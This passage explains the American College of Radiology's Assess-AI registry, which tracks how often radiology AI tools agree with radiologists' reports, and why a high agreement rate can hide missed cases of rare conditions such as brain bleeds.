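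The American College of Radiology runs a registry for this purpose, Assess-AI, which it launched in November 2024. Hospitals send it the tools' results and radiology reports with patients' identities removed. A language model extracts the findings from the reports, and the registry calculates how often the tool and the report agree. It covers 12 uses, including brain bleeds, pulmonary embolism and pneumothorax. Each hospital can compare its results with national figures and those of similar facilities, and investigate disagreements locally.

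The comparison helps to locate a fault. If agreement falls at one hospital but not at others with the same version, the cause is probably local, such as a new scanner. If it falls everywhere after an update, the software is the more likely cause. These comparisons are possible because the registry also records scanners, protocols and software versions.

However, agreement with the radiologist doesn't prove that the tool is accurate, because the registry also counts a scan as an agreement when both miss the same bleed. The overall agreement rate also barely changes when the tool misses more cases of a rare disease. In the example with 1% prevalence, a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85% would lower overall agreement only from 90.05% to 89.95%. Hospitals therefore need to look separately at the bleeds that radiologists reported on unflagged scans.

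The College's proposal to make registry participation compulsory for exempted devices lapsed when the FDA refused the exemption. The College is also preparing a formal accreditation programme for hospitals that use AI, with approval expected in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists keeps a registry of which hospitals use which tools. A hospital that notices a problem can use the registry to find others with the same product and ask whether they have seen the problem too, but the registry doesn't measure the tools' performance.
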